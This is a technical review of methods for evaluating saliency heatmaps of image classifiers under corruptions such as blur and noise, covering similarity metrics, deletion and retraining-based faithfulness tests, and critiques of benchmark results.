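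This is a good reason to show people where the object is, but not to call the result an explanation of the model. If the model calls the blurred animal a dog because of the grass, a heatmap on the dog helps the user confirm this label but hides the risk that the model will call the next blurred animal on a lawn a dog too. Better decisions by users don't show that a heatmap explains the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because meaningful words would indicate a correct answer, but the highlights would not show how the model reasoned.

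Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who favour stable explanations, also think the answer depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise. Someone who also wants to learn about the subject of the pictures needs the features that the model uses consistently across similar inputs. For that purpose, they would require explanations to be at least as stable as the model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further and argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones. That is reasonable if the model's reasoning is stable and the attribution method is noisy, because features that stay highlighted under small changes are then more likely to reflect that reasoning. The argument does not hold for the blurred dog, where the model's reasoning has changed.

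The clean heatmap is still useful for testing the model and the attribution method together. Ideally, the classifier keeps relying on the dog and the heatmap shows this. If the heatmap moves, the model, the attribution method, or both have failed, and further tests are needed to find out which. For example, one could replace the grass with plain grey and see whether the score for "dog" collapses.

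### Predicted class or true class

Most attribution methods explain a particular class, and when blur changes the prediction, researchers have to choose which one. Suppose a different amount of blur gives these totals:

| Class explained | Evidence from the animal | Evidence from the grass | Total | Share of evidence from the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 4 | 1 | 5 | 80% |
| "Sheep" | 2 | 4 | 6 | 33% |

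On the corrupted photograph, the model predicts "sheep" instead of "dog". The researchers can make a heatmap for either the true class or the predicted class, and both heatmaps would be faithful to the model. On the sharp photograph, 80% of the evidence for "dog" came from the animal. If the researchers explain the true class both times, that share stays at 80%. If they explain the predicted class each time, it drops to 33%.

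The heatmap for "sheep" shows why the model misclassified the blurred dog, which is what someone investigating the error needs. But comparing it with the clean image's heatmap for "dog" mixes two changes, the blur and the switch to another class. Using "dog" for both images isolates the effect of the blur, but it explains an answer the model didn't give for the blurred image. It also requires the correct label, which a user of the system normally doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues use the correct label during training and let the user choose the class afterwards.

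### Only the predictions that survived

The usual way to avoid this problem is to drop every image whose prediction changed. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, require this in their benchmark. They argue that comparing heatmaps for two different predicted classes measures the model's sensitivity rather than the explanation's weakness. They also report the retention rate, which is the share of images that keep their prediction. They stress that a perfectly stable method may still highlight irrelevant features.

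The filter makes the comparison cleaner, but the images that pass it are not a random sample. They tend to be the easy ones, with a large, clear object or a prediction that was confident from the start, so the filter can hide part of the corruption's effect on the heatmaps. Suppose 900 of 1,000 photographs keep their prediction under mild blur, and their heatmaps have an average similarity of 0.80 to the clean versions. Under strong blur, only 300 keep their prediction, with an average of 0.70. The average has fallen by 0.10, but if those same 300 photographs averaged 0.90 under mild blur, their similarity fell by 0.20.

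Comparisons between models have the same weakness. If a fragile network keeps 30% of its predictions and a robust one keeps 90%, the fragile network's stability score comes from its easiest images, while the robust network's score also includes many difficult ones. It would be fairer to compare them on images where both keep their predictions, and to report the retention rates too. Those rates also need checking, because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar give an average retention of 63.3% for ImageNet, but even the highest rates they list for their five types of change average only 41%.

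The model's confidence can also drop sharply while its prediction stays the same. In the blurred-dog example, the lead over "sheep" shrinks from 3 points to 0.5, and the image still passes the filter. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention limiting the change in confidence as a possible extension. Ju and colleagues suggest leaving out low-confidence predictions, arguing that the reasoning behind them is more random. Either rule would make the model's reasoning more comparable between the two images, but would leave an even easier set of photographs.

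### Heatmaps that are wrong before any corruption

A heatmap can also be unfaithful on the clean photograph, in which case matching it would only preserve the error. One cause is Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients, which, as Draelos and Carin show, can highlight regions that lower the class score. HiResCAM, which skips the averaging, avoids this error in a network whose last convolutional layer feeds directly into one final layer. The score for class $c$ is then a sum over all feature maps $A^k$ and grid cells $(i,j)$, plus a constant:

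$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w^k_{ij}\, A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient for each cell is its weight $w^k_{ij}$, so HiResCAM's heatmap consists of the very terms that make up the score.

For the standard ResNet-50, the two methods give the same heatmap at the last convolutional layer, so this criticism of Grad-CAM doesn't apply. But the exact accounting covers only the cells of that layer's grid. Each cell draws on a large part of the photograph, so a cell over the dog can carry information about the grass.

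Draelos and Carin also explain why overlap with the object can't show that a heatmap is correct. If a model recognises boats by the water, the heatmap should highlight the water. On a ResNet-34 modified so that the two methods differ, Grad-CAM departed from the model's calculation and HiResCAM did not. Grad-CAM still overlapped the labelled objects slightly better (31.8% against 29.1%), and for most classes crowd workers more often judged it better focused.

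Some heatmap methods barely depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests to detect this. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the heatmap changes. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels, so it can only memorise its training images, and compares its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network. A heatmap that stays the same in either test can't be explaining what the network has learned.

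Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed the first test because its heatmaps stayed practically the same no matter how many layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any model. An edge detector would also do well in many stability tests, because brightening a photo of a dog doesn't change the dog's outline. In Tětková and Hansen's experiments, Guided Backpropagation was among the most stable methods but did poorly on a test of faithfulness.

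With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost at once. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) traced the outline to the factor $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the image and the baseline, which multiplies the gradients. Without this factor, the heatmaps soon looked random.

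The same factor complicates tests on corrupted images. If noise brightens a pixel from 0.5 to 0.8 and the baseline is black, the pixel's score rises by 60% even if its average gradient is unchanged. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing heatmaps with and without the factor, which would help separate the effect of changed pixel values from the effect of changed gradients.

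## How can the change in a heatmap be measured?

Evaluating the heatmap of a corrupted image requires at least two measurements, one of stability and one of faithfulness. Stability formulas compare this heatmap with the clean image's heatmap, and the same pair can score as similar under one formula and different under another. Faithfulness tests remove parts of the image and measure how the prediction changes, which is harder to interpret when the image is already corrupted.

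### Comparing two heatmaps

Take a heatmap with only six cells:

| Cell | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Corrupted image | 7 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The two strongest cells have swapped places, and so have the two weakest.

Pearson correlation measures whether cells that score above average in one heatmap also do so in the other. For heatmaps $a$ and $b$ with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$,

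$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

Both averages are 4.5 here, so $r = 42.5/47.5$, or about 0.89. Identical heatmaps score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

Spearman rank correlation applies the same formula to the cells' ranks. If no two cells tie and $d_i$ is the change in the rank of cell $i$, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{24}{210} \approx 0.89$$

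Swapping E and F counts exactly as much as swapping A and B, although someone reading the heatmap would probably notice only the swap of A and B.

Top-$k$ overlap looks only at the strongest cells. The Jaccard version divides the number of cells that are in both top-$k$ sets by the number that are in at least one:

$$J_k = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(a)\cap \mathrm{top}_k(b)|}{|\mathrm{top}_k(a)\cup \mathrm{top}_k(b)|}$$

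The two strongest cells are A and B both before and after, so $J_2 = 1$, but the strongest cell changes from A to B, so $J_1 = 0$. The same heatmap can therefore be rated perfectly stable or completely unstable, depending only on $k$.

Rank-biased overlap avoids a fixed cut-off. Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, divide the clean photograph into segments of similar pixels, average the heatmap within each segment, and rank the segments. They then compare the two rankings $R$ and $R'$ at every depth $d$, with more weight on the top:

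$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|R_{1:d}\cap R'_{1:d}|}{d}, \qquad p = 0.9$$

If each cell is a segment, the shared fractions at depths 1 to 6 are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0.8 and 1. Counting the lists as fully matched beyond depth 6 gives a score of 0.89 with $p = 0.9$, or 0.49 with $p = 0.5$. If the sum instead stops at the sixth segment, two identical rankings score only 0.47 with $p = 0.9$, and a picture with more segments scores higher even when its rankings agree no better.

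Structural similarity, or SSIM, comes from research on image quality. It compares the means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ of two heatmaps inside a small sliding window, then averages over all positions:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use windows of 11 by 11 pixels and first rescale each heatmap to run from 0 to 1. Treating the six cells as one window gives about 0.90. A window that is blank in both heatmaps scores 1, so two sparse heatmaps can score about 0.9 just because 90% of each is empty.

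The local Lipschitz ratio, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used in their work on unstable explanations, also takes into account how much the image changed. If $E(x)$ is the heatmap of image $x$, it is the largest value of

$$\frac{\|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

over all small changes $\delta$. The six-cell heatmap moved by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. If the image moved by 2, this change gives a ratio of 1.6, and if the image moved by 20, it gives 0.16. That is a problem on ImageNet-C. Gaussian noise at severity 5 is 4.75 times as strong as at severity 1, so before clipping, the same disturbance of the heatmap looks almost five times more stable at severity 5. The ratio is also meant for a search over tiny changes, whereas ImageNet-C supplies one large change per file.

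Each measure misses a different kind of change:

| Measure | Score in the example | A change that leaves the score the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.89 | The whole heatmap fades evenly |
| Spearman | 0.89 | The strongest cell becomes ten times stronger |
| SSIM after rescaling | 0.90 | The whole heatmap fades evenly |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | The top two swap, or anything changes below them |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.89 | The highlight moves within one segment |
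| Lipschitz ratio | 1.6 for an image change of 2 | The same amount of change happens elsewhere in the picture |

Sarkar and colleagues show that the choice of measure matters on real images. In one of their examples, the ranking of the segments changed a lot but the normalised pixel-by-pixel distance was small. In another, the ranking hardly changed but the distance was large.

Another weakness of Pearson, Spearman and top-$k$ overlap is that they compare each pixel only with the pixel in the same position, so a heatmap that shifts a few pixels with the object can score badly. Most ImageNet-C corruptions leave the object in place, but elastic transformation moves it. Researchers who generate that distortion themselves can apply the same displacement to the clean heatmap before comparing the two.

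### Why coarse heatmaps look stable

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which has 49 values for ResNet-50, acts as a low-pass filter, removing fine disturbances before they can affect the ranking.

This effect can be large. Suppose two pixel-level heatmaps share the same broad pattern, and each has its own random noise with the same variance as the pattern. Their correlation is 0.5. If the pattern is constant within blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, averaging over each block divides the noise variance by 1,024 and raises the correlation to 0.999. A high rank correlation for Grad-CAM is therefore partly due to its coarse resolution, and a fairer comparison would average the pixel-level heatmaps over the same 7 by 7 grid.

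The strongest cells can change even when the rank correlation stays high. If the two strongest of the 49 cells swap ranks, the rank correlation of the grid is still 0.9999. But smooth enlargement puts the highest values around the centre of the strongest cell, so the top pixels move at least 32 pixels and the top-100 overlap drops to zero. In Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's benchmark, Grad-CAM scored 0.97 on rank correlation but only 0.31 on top-100 overlap on ImageNet.

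For pixel-level methods such as Integrated Gradients, the top 100 is a harsh test because it covers only 0.07% of the 150,528 values in each of the benchmark's heatmaps. Many pixels on a dog's head may have nearly equal scores, so a little noise can change which 100 rank highest. A pixel that drops to 101st place counts as a complete miss, even if its neighbour replaces it. The Jaccard formula is also strict, since two sets that share half their members score 0.33 rather than 0.5.

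A low score on this test can still be well above chance. Two random sets of 100 values would share 0.07 values on average, an overlap of about 0.0003. Integrated Gradients' score of 0.06 means the two sets share about 11 of their 100 values.

Rank correlation in the same benchmark needs the opposite correction. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale it to $(\rho+1)/2$, so unrelated heatmaps score 0.5 instead of 0. Their composite scores match the listed results only if those results are already rescaled. In that case, Integrated Gradients' 0.60 on ImageNet corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.21, and Grad-CAM's 0.97 to about 0.93.

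### Single scores for reliability

Several groups have tried to turn such comparisons into one score. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose the Explanation Reliability Index:

$$\mathrm{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}$$

The index $\Delta(x)$ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after small, non-adversarial changes. It has separate versions for input noise, duplicated features, model retraining, shifts in the data and successive moments in a time series. Averaging over typical changes suits common corruptions better than searching for the worst case.

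But the index depends on the units of the heatmap. With straight-line distance, the six-cell example scores 1/(1 + 3.16), or 0.24. Dividing both heatmaps by 100 raises the score to 0.97. Sengupta and colleagues found that the ranking of methods stayed similar under three distance measures. However, they left image results out of their main comparison because distances in image space are not directly comparable with those in other data.

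They also stress that a reliable explanation may be useless, since one that never changes gets the maximum score of 1. In one of their tests, features chosen by such an explanation predicted nothing, while features from a gradient method that scored 0.21 explained 87% of the variation. On small images, Integrated Gradients scored 0.99 for stability under noise, but its heatmaps mainly highlighted edges, and removing the highlighted pixels did not steadily lower the model's confidence.

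To penalize constant heatmaps, Sarkar and colleagues multiply consistency by responsiveness. Consistency is the median rank-biased overlap for images that keep their prediction. Responsiveness is how well the overlap alone separates kept from changed predictions, measured as the area under a classifier's ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. But a constant heatmap still scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while a method with a consistency of 0.6 and a responsiveness of 0.8 scores only 0.48, so the two numbers are more informative when reported separately.

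### Removing what the heatmap highlights

If a heatmap correctly marks the pixels behind a prediction, removing those pixels should quickly weaken the prediction. The oldest version of this test is called pixel flipping because *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) inverted pixels one at a time in images of handwritten digits, where pixels are almost purely black or white. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) extended the test to regions of photographs. Its score, AOPC, is the average drop in the model's output over the removal steps, so a larger value indicates a better heatmap.

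Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two versions that are now most common:

- **Deletion** removes pixels from the most to the least important and plots the probability of the predicted class against the share removed. A small area under the curve is good.
- **Insertion** starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first. A large area is good.

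Suppose the probability of "dog" starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as a researcher deletes the pixels a quarter at a time. The area under this curve is 0.29. With a poorer heatmap, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and the area 0.54.

Some papers remove the least important pixels first, as *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) does. With this order, a large area under the curve is good, even though the paper calls the result a deletion score. *READ* (2026) points out that removing pixels in this order produces the same images as insertion if both methods replace missing pixels in the same way.

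A network can't process a picture with holes, so missing pixels have to be replaced, and the replacement can affect the prediction. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may take an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. They therefore insert pixels into a blurred picture, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

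The choice of filling can change the result of the test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared several fillings on a transformer that classifies breast scans. With black patches, the deletion area was nearly the same for Grad-CAM (0.347) and a random ranking (0.355). Blocking the removed patches inside the network's attention computation instead gave 0.336 for Grad-CAM and 0.512 for the random ranking. This attention masking leaves no visible patch in the picture, but it works only for transformers.

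A random ranking can score better than a heatmap on deletion. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of leaf diseases, the deletion areas, where lower is better, were 0.356 and 0.340 for two Grad-CAM variants and 0.225 for random removal. The paper attributes this to the leaf filling most of the frame, so that plenty of evidence remains after one compact region is removed. Another possible reason is that randomly scattered missing pixels look like impulse noise, the corruption on which ResNet-50 does worst. On insertion, both variants scored better than the random ranking.

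### Two kinds of damage at once

The removal test damages an image that the corruption has already damaged, and the combined effect depends on the type of corruption. A patch in the image's average colour almost blends into a photograph with severely reduced contrast, but it stands out on a noisy photograph because it is smooth. A blurred starting picture is a poor choice for the insertion test if the photograph itself has strong defocus blur, because the starting picture already looks much like the finished one. A good and a bad heatmap may then get nearly the same score.

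Lower confidence also distorts the scores. If corruption halves the probability of "dog" at every step in the example above, the deletion area falls from 0.29 to 0.14, so the heatmap appears more faithful. AOPC has the opposite bias, because a smaller starting probability leaves less room for a drop. Dividing each curve by its starting value removes this effect, but the result is unreliable when the starting value is near zero.

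### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much removing pixels lowers a network's accuracy, apart from the effect of the lost information. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the ordinary network had failed mainly because it had never seen pictures of this kind.

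Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Make a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger loss means a better heatmap.

By this test, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps did much better.

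ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Removing important pixels may also leave accuracy high if other pixels contain the same information. And the new network is not the one that produced the heatmaps, a concern Tan also reports in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*.

This last limit is worse for corrupted images. Retraining on foggy images with holes would adapt the network to fog as well as to holes, but the test is meant to explain a network that wasn't trained on fog. ROAR can't separate the two kinds of damage without changing the behaviour under study.

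### Filling the holes better

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", uses the original network without retraining it and makes the removed areas harder to detect. It addresses a flaw in ROAR that Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) identified in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. A network trained only on the shapes of the areas removed from small images, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. If the removed area has the outline of a horse, a retrained network can still classify the image as a horse, so a good heatmap gets a bad score.

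Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all missing pixels together, then adds a little noise.

Before this change, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight heatmap methods, with a rank correlation of 0.01. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.58. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings, so the researchers dropped it, and the time to evaluate one method fell from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

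A correlation of 0.58 still leaves much disagreement, and some of it may be legitimate, since a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than important ones. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) raises a more serious objection. Blurring a finished heatmap can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

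The reason seems to be the shape of the removed area. Networks retrained on bird photographs with a random half of the pixels removed reached 71% accuracy, but only 28% when the missing half was a single random rectangle. A compact hole destroys more of the bird than scattered missing pixels do. These tests therefore favour smooth heatmaps, and Song and colleagues advise reporting each heatmap's smoothness alongside its score.

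ROAD also suits some corruptions better than others. Averaging eight neighbours reduces noise. If a photograph has independent noise at every pixel, a filled pixel keeps only about 37% of the noise around it before ROAD adds its own, so the network may again be able to detect the filled areas. No filling is neutral for all 15 corruptions, so a result is more convincing if it holds for two different fillings.

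### A protocol for ImageNet-C

A test of heatmaps on ImageNet-C could combine these measures as follows:

1. **Fix the settings in advance.** Choose the network, the layer for Grad-CAM, the baseline for Integrated Gradients and the value of $k$ before seeing results. Use the released image files.
2. **Report all 75 conditions.** Give results for every corruption at every severity, with the retention rate and the number of images behind each average. If only 5% of 2,000 images keep their prediction, the average rests on 100 pictures.
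3. **Separate kept from changed predictions.** For kept predictions, also report the images that keep theirs at all five severities, so that the severities compare the same pictures. For changed predictions, make one heatmap for the old class and one for the new.
4. **Use more than one similarity measure.** Combine ordinary rank correlation with the overlap of the top 10% of pixels, for which chance gives about 0.05. Compare methods at a common resolution as well as at their own.
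5. **Include heatmaps that can't be explanations.** Give Grad-CAM a random 7 by 7 grid as its rival and pixel-level methods random pixels, so that smoothness doesn't decide the comparison. Add an edge detector, as Hooker and colleagues do, and a fixed blob in the centre, as *READ* does, because photographers tend to put the object there.
6. **Test faithfulness on both versions of each image.** Run ROAD in both removal orders and repeat it with a second filling. Divide each curve by its starting probability, and report how far the heatmap beats the random one on the same picture.

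The last step should include images the network misclassifies, which *What Pixels Are Enough?* leaves out. The test uses the predicted class, so it doesn't need the correct label.

Stability and faithfulness results are most useful when they come from the same images. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes a network whose Grad-CAM heatmaps had a median similarity of about 0.99 under mild changes but did poorly on deletion. The paper suggests that the heatmaps may have kept highlighting the same irrelevant region. If a heatmap moves under fog but still outperforms the random heatmap by as much as before, the likelier explanation is that the model now relies on something else.

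The protocol is practical to run on a sample. With 1,000 photographs, each heatmap method needs 75,000 heatmaps for the corrupted images and 1,000 for the clean ones. Nine removal levels, two orders and two fillings add 36 predictions per heatmap. The total is about 2.7 million predictions, fewer than the 3.75 million in one full ImageNet-C test.

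## Do heatmaps change more than predictions when images are corrupted?

Heatmaps computed pixel by pixel from gradients often change a lot while the prediction barely changes. Grad-CAM's coarser maps usually change less, although in some networks they also change a lot. This evidence comes from five studies that mostly used mild corruptions, and two of them report numbers that can't all be right. The studies measure how much heatmaps change but rarely test whether the change is correct, and none combines a faithfulness test with all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities.

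### Heatmap stability divided by prediction stability

Tětková and Hansen (2023) made the most direct comparison. They drew 500 random ImageNet photographs and kept the 391 that their ResNet-50 classified correctly. They changed the brightness, hue or saturation of each picture in equal steps, and in separate runs rotated, shifted or rescaled it. At every step they recorded the probability of the correct class and the Pearson correlation between the new and original heatmaps. For a rotated picture, they rotated the original heatmap by the same angle before comparing.

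This gives two curves for each picture, one for the prediction and one for the heatmap. Tětková and Hansen shift the probability curve so that it starts at 1, as the correlation curve does, and divide the average heights:

$$S = \frac{\text{average heatmap correlation}}{\text{average shifted probability}}$$

Suppose the probability of "dog" falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.8 as the picture gets brighter or darker. The shifted curve falls from 1 to 0.9 and averages 0.95. If the heatmap's correlation with the original averages 0.45, then $S$ is 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47. A value below 1 means the prediction was more stable than the heatmap.

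These are some of the results:

| Method | Brightness | Hue | Saturation | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Relevance propagation, weakest variant | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Relevance propagation, strongest variant | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

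Most values are below 1, and Tětková and Hansen conclude that explanations are typically less robust than classification. But $S$ compares a correlation with a probability, which have no common unit. For example, averaging a gradient map over blocks of pixels would raise its correlation, and therefore $S$, without changing the prediction. All methods in a column share the same prediction curves, so their ranking depends only on the heatmaps.

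Tětková and Hansen chose the range of each change so that the average probability of the correct class dropped by at least 10% at one end. If the drop stayed close to 10%, the average correlation for plain gradients under brightness changes was only about 0.42 to 0.47, so gradient maps lost much of their original pattern under changes that slightly reduced the network's confidence.

Rotation may make the pixel-level maps look worse than they are. Rotating an image by 10 degrees requires interpolating between pixels, which alone may lower a fine-grained map's correlation. Shifting an image by whole pixels needs no interpolation, and plain gradients scored almost twice as high on shifts as on rotations.

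Guided Backpropagation's near-perfect stability doesn't show that its heatmaps are good, because they depend little on the network, as the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues showed. The method also did poorly on Tětková and Hansen's faithfulness test, in which they blackened up to 20% of the pixels, starting with the most important, and measured how far the probability fell.

The three variants of relevance propagation did well on both stability and faithfulness, which makes them the best candidates in this study. They differ only in the rules that divide relevance between inputs, yet their brightness scores range from 0.63 to 0.92, so anyone who reports that "relevance propagation" is stable has to specify the rules. The faithfulness test used only clean photographs, so it can't show whether the heatmap of a brightened picture was correct.

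Tětková and Hansen tested whether training on altered pictures makes a network's heatmaps steadier. They trained two copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, one on pictures that were only cropped, mirrored and partly erased, and the other on pictures with a wide range of random alterations. The two copies differed negligibly in heatmap stability under brightness changes. Overall, VGG16 and a small EfficientNet, another convolutional network, showed similar tendencies to ResNet-50.

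### Keeping only unchanged predictions

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's Feature Attribution Stability Suite (FASS), from 2026, compares heatmaps only when the network's prediction stays the same after the picture is changed, instead of dividing one kind of stability by another. They tested four attribution methods on four networks with pictures from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects. They changed each picture in five ways, each at one fixed strength: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, brightening by a factor of 1.5, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and JPEG compression at quality 40.

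The composite score averages structural similarity, rescaled rank correlation and the overlap of the top 100 values. Grad-CAM scores highest on ImageNet, at 0.72. Integrated Gradients scores 0.46, GradientSHAP, a related method that uses random sampling, scores 0.43, and LIME scores 0.33.

A composite score of 0.46 is only slightly above what unrelated heatmaps could get. Because the rank correlation is rescaled, two unrelated heatmaps with the same structural similarity as Integrated Gradients has here (0.71) would still score 0.40.

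The appendices of the same paper give separate scores for each network and type of change, and they don't lead back to the headline figures. This table sets the ImageNet scores from the main text beside averages of the appendix scores over the four networks:

| Method | Main text | Appendix, all five changes | Appendix, rotation | Appendix, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
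| Integrated Gradients | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Grad-CAM's 0.72 is lower than its score on any single network, which ranges from 0.79 for ResNet-50 to 0.83 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. Weighting conditions by their number of pictures doesn't explain the gap, because rotation and noise supply nearly all the pictures and both average above 0.72. The methods rank in the same order either way, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

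Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's average ImageNet retention rate of 63.3% is too high because, as their appendix figures show, it covers only rotation and noise. Retention for the other three changes was below 0.1% on every network, and including them lowers the average to about 25%. The averages for CIFAR-10 and COCO appear to include all five changes, so ImageNet's apparent advantage over COCO (63.3% against 28.9%) comes from leaving three changes out of its average.

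A retention rate below 0.1% is hard to believe. JPEG quality 40 is milder than anything in ImageNet-C. The ResNet-50 in the original benchmark was right on about 76% of clean images and 53% of the compressed ones, so it must have kept its correct prediction on at least 29% of the images. The brightness result conflicts with ImageNet-C in the same way, and with the modest loss of confidence that Tětková and Hansen measured.

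The main text contains another contradiction, giving 553 as the size of the smallest group of retained pictures when 0.1% of the 40,000 ImageNet photographs is 40. The most likely cause seems to be an error in processing the pictures or counting the predictions. Until someone finds it, the scores for brightness, shifts and JPEG compression are best ignored.

Retention is adequate for rotation, but Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, unlike Tětková and Hansen, compare the two heatmaps without rotating one to align with the other. A 15-degree rotation moves a point 80 pixels from the centre by about 21 pixels, so even a heatmap that followed the object perfectly would score lower. They conclude that geometric changes disturb explanations more than noise does, but some of that difference comes from the misalignment.

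Another reason to be cautious about the COCO results is that the researchers gave the networks a new final layer for COCO's 80 categories but did not train them on the new data. If that layer kept its random starting weights, its predictions were arbitrary, and the heatmaps explained arbitrary classes.

Gaussian noise on ImageNet is therefore the most useful condition. Its strength falls between severities 2 and 3 of ImageNet-C, and the networks kept about 70% of their predictions. Grad-CAM scored 0.88 and Integrated Gradients 0.67. Grad-CAM's lead was large on ResNet-50 (0.88 against 0.64) and small on a vision transformer (0.82 against 0.77). Some of the lead is due to Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

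Whether Grad-CAM is more stable than Integrated Gradients depends on the measure and the model. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, 2026) reports a sensitivity score, for which lower is better, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.575 and Integrated Gradients 0.350, the reverse of their order on FASS. With CLIP's image encoder, Grad-CAM was slightly better, at 0.299 against 0.339.

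### Medical images with steady accuracy and shifting heatmaps

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues report both accuracy and heatmap similarity under corruptions similar to those in ImageNet-C. They fine-tuned eight networks on photographs of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays of children, then corrupted the images with reduced contrast, JPEG compression or speckle noise.

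The results for ResNet-50 on skin lesions show how much depends on the method. The heatmap columns give the structural similarity between the maps of the clean and the damaged image:

| Image | Accuracy (%) | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91 | – | – | – | – |
| Reduced contrast | 90 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
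| Speckle noise | 73 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

Grad-CAM++ is a version of Grad-CAM with more elaborate weights, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image. Reducing contrast lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by one point. It barely changed the Grad-CAM maps but changed the Integrated Gradients maps a lot.

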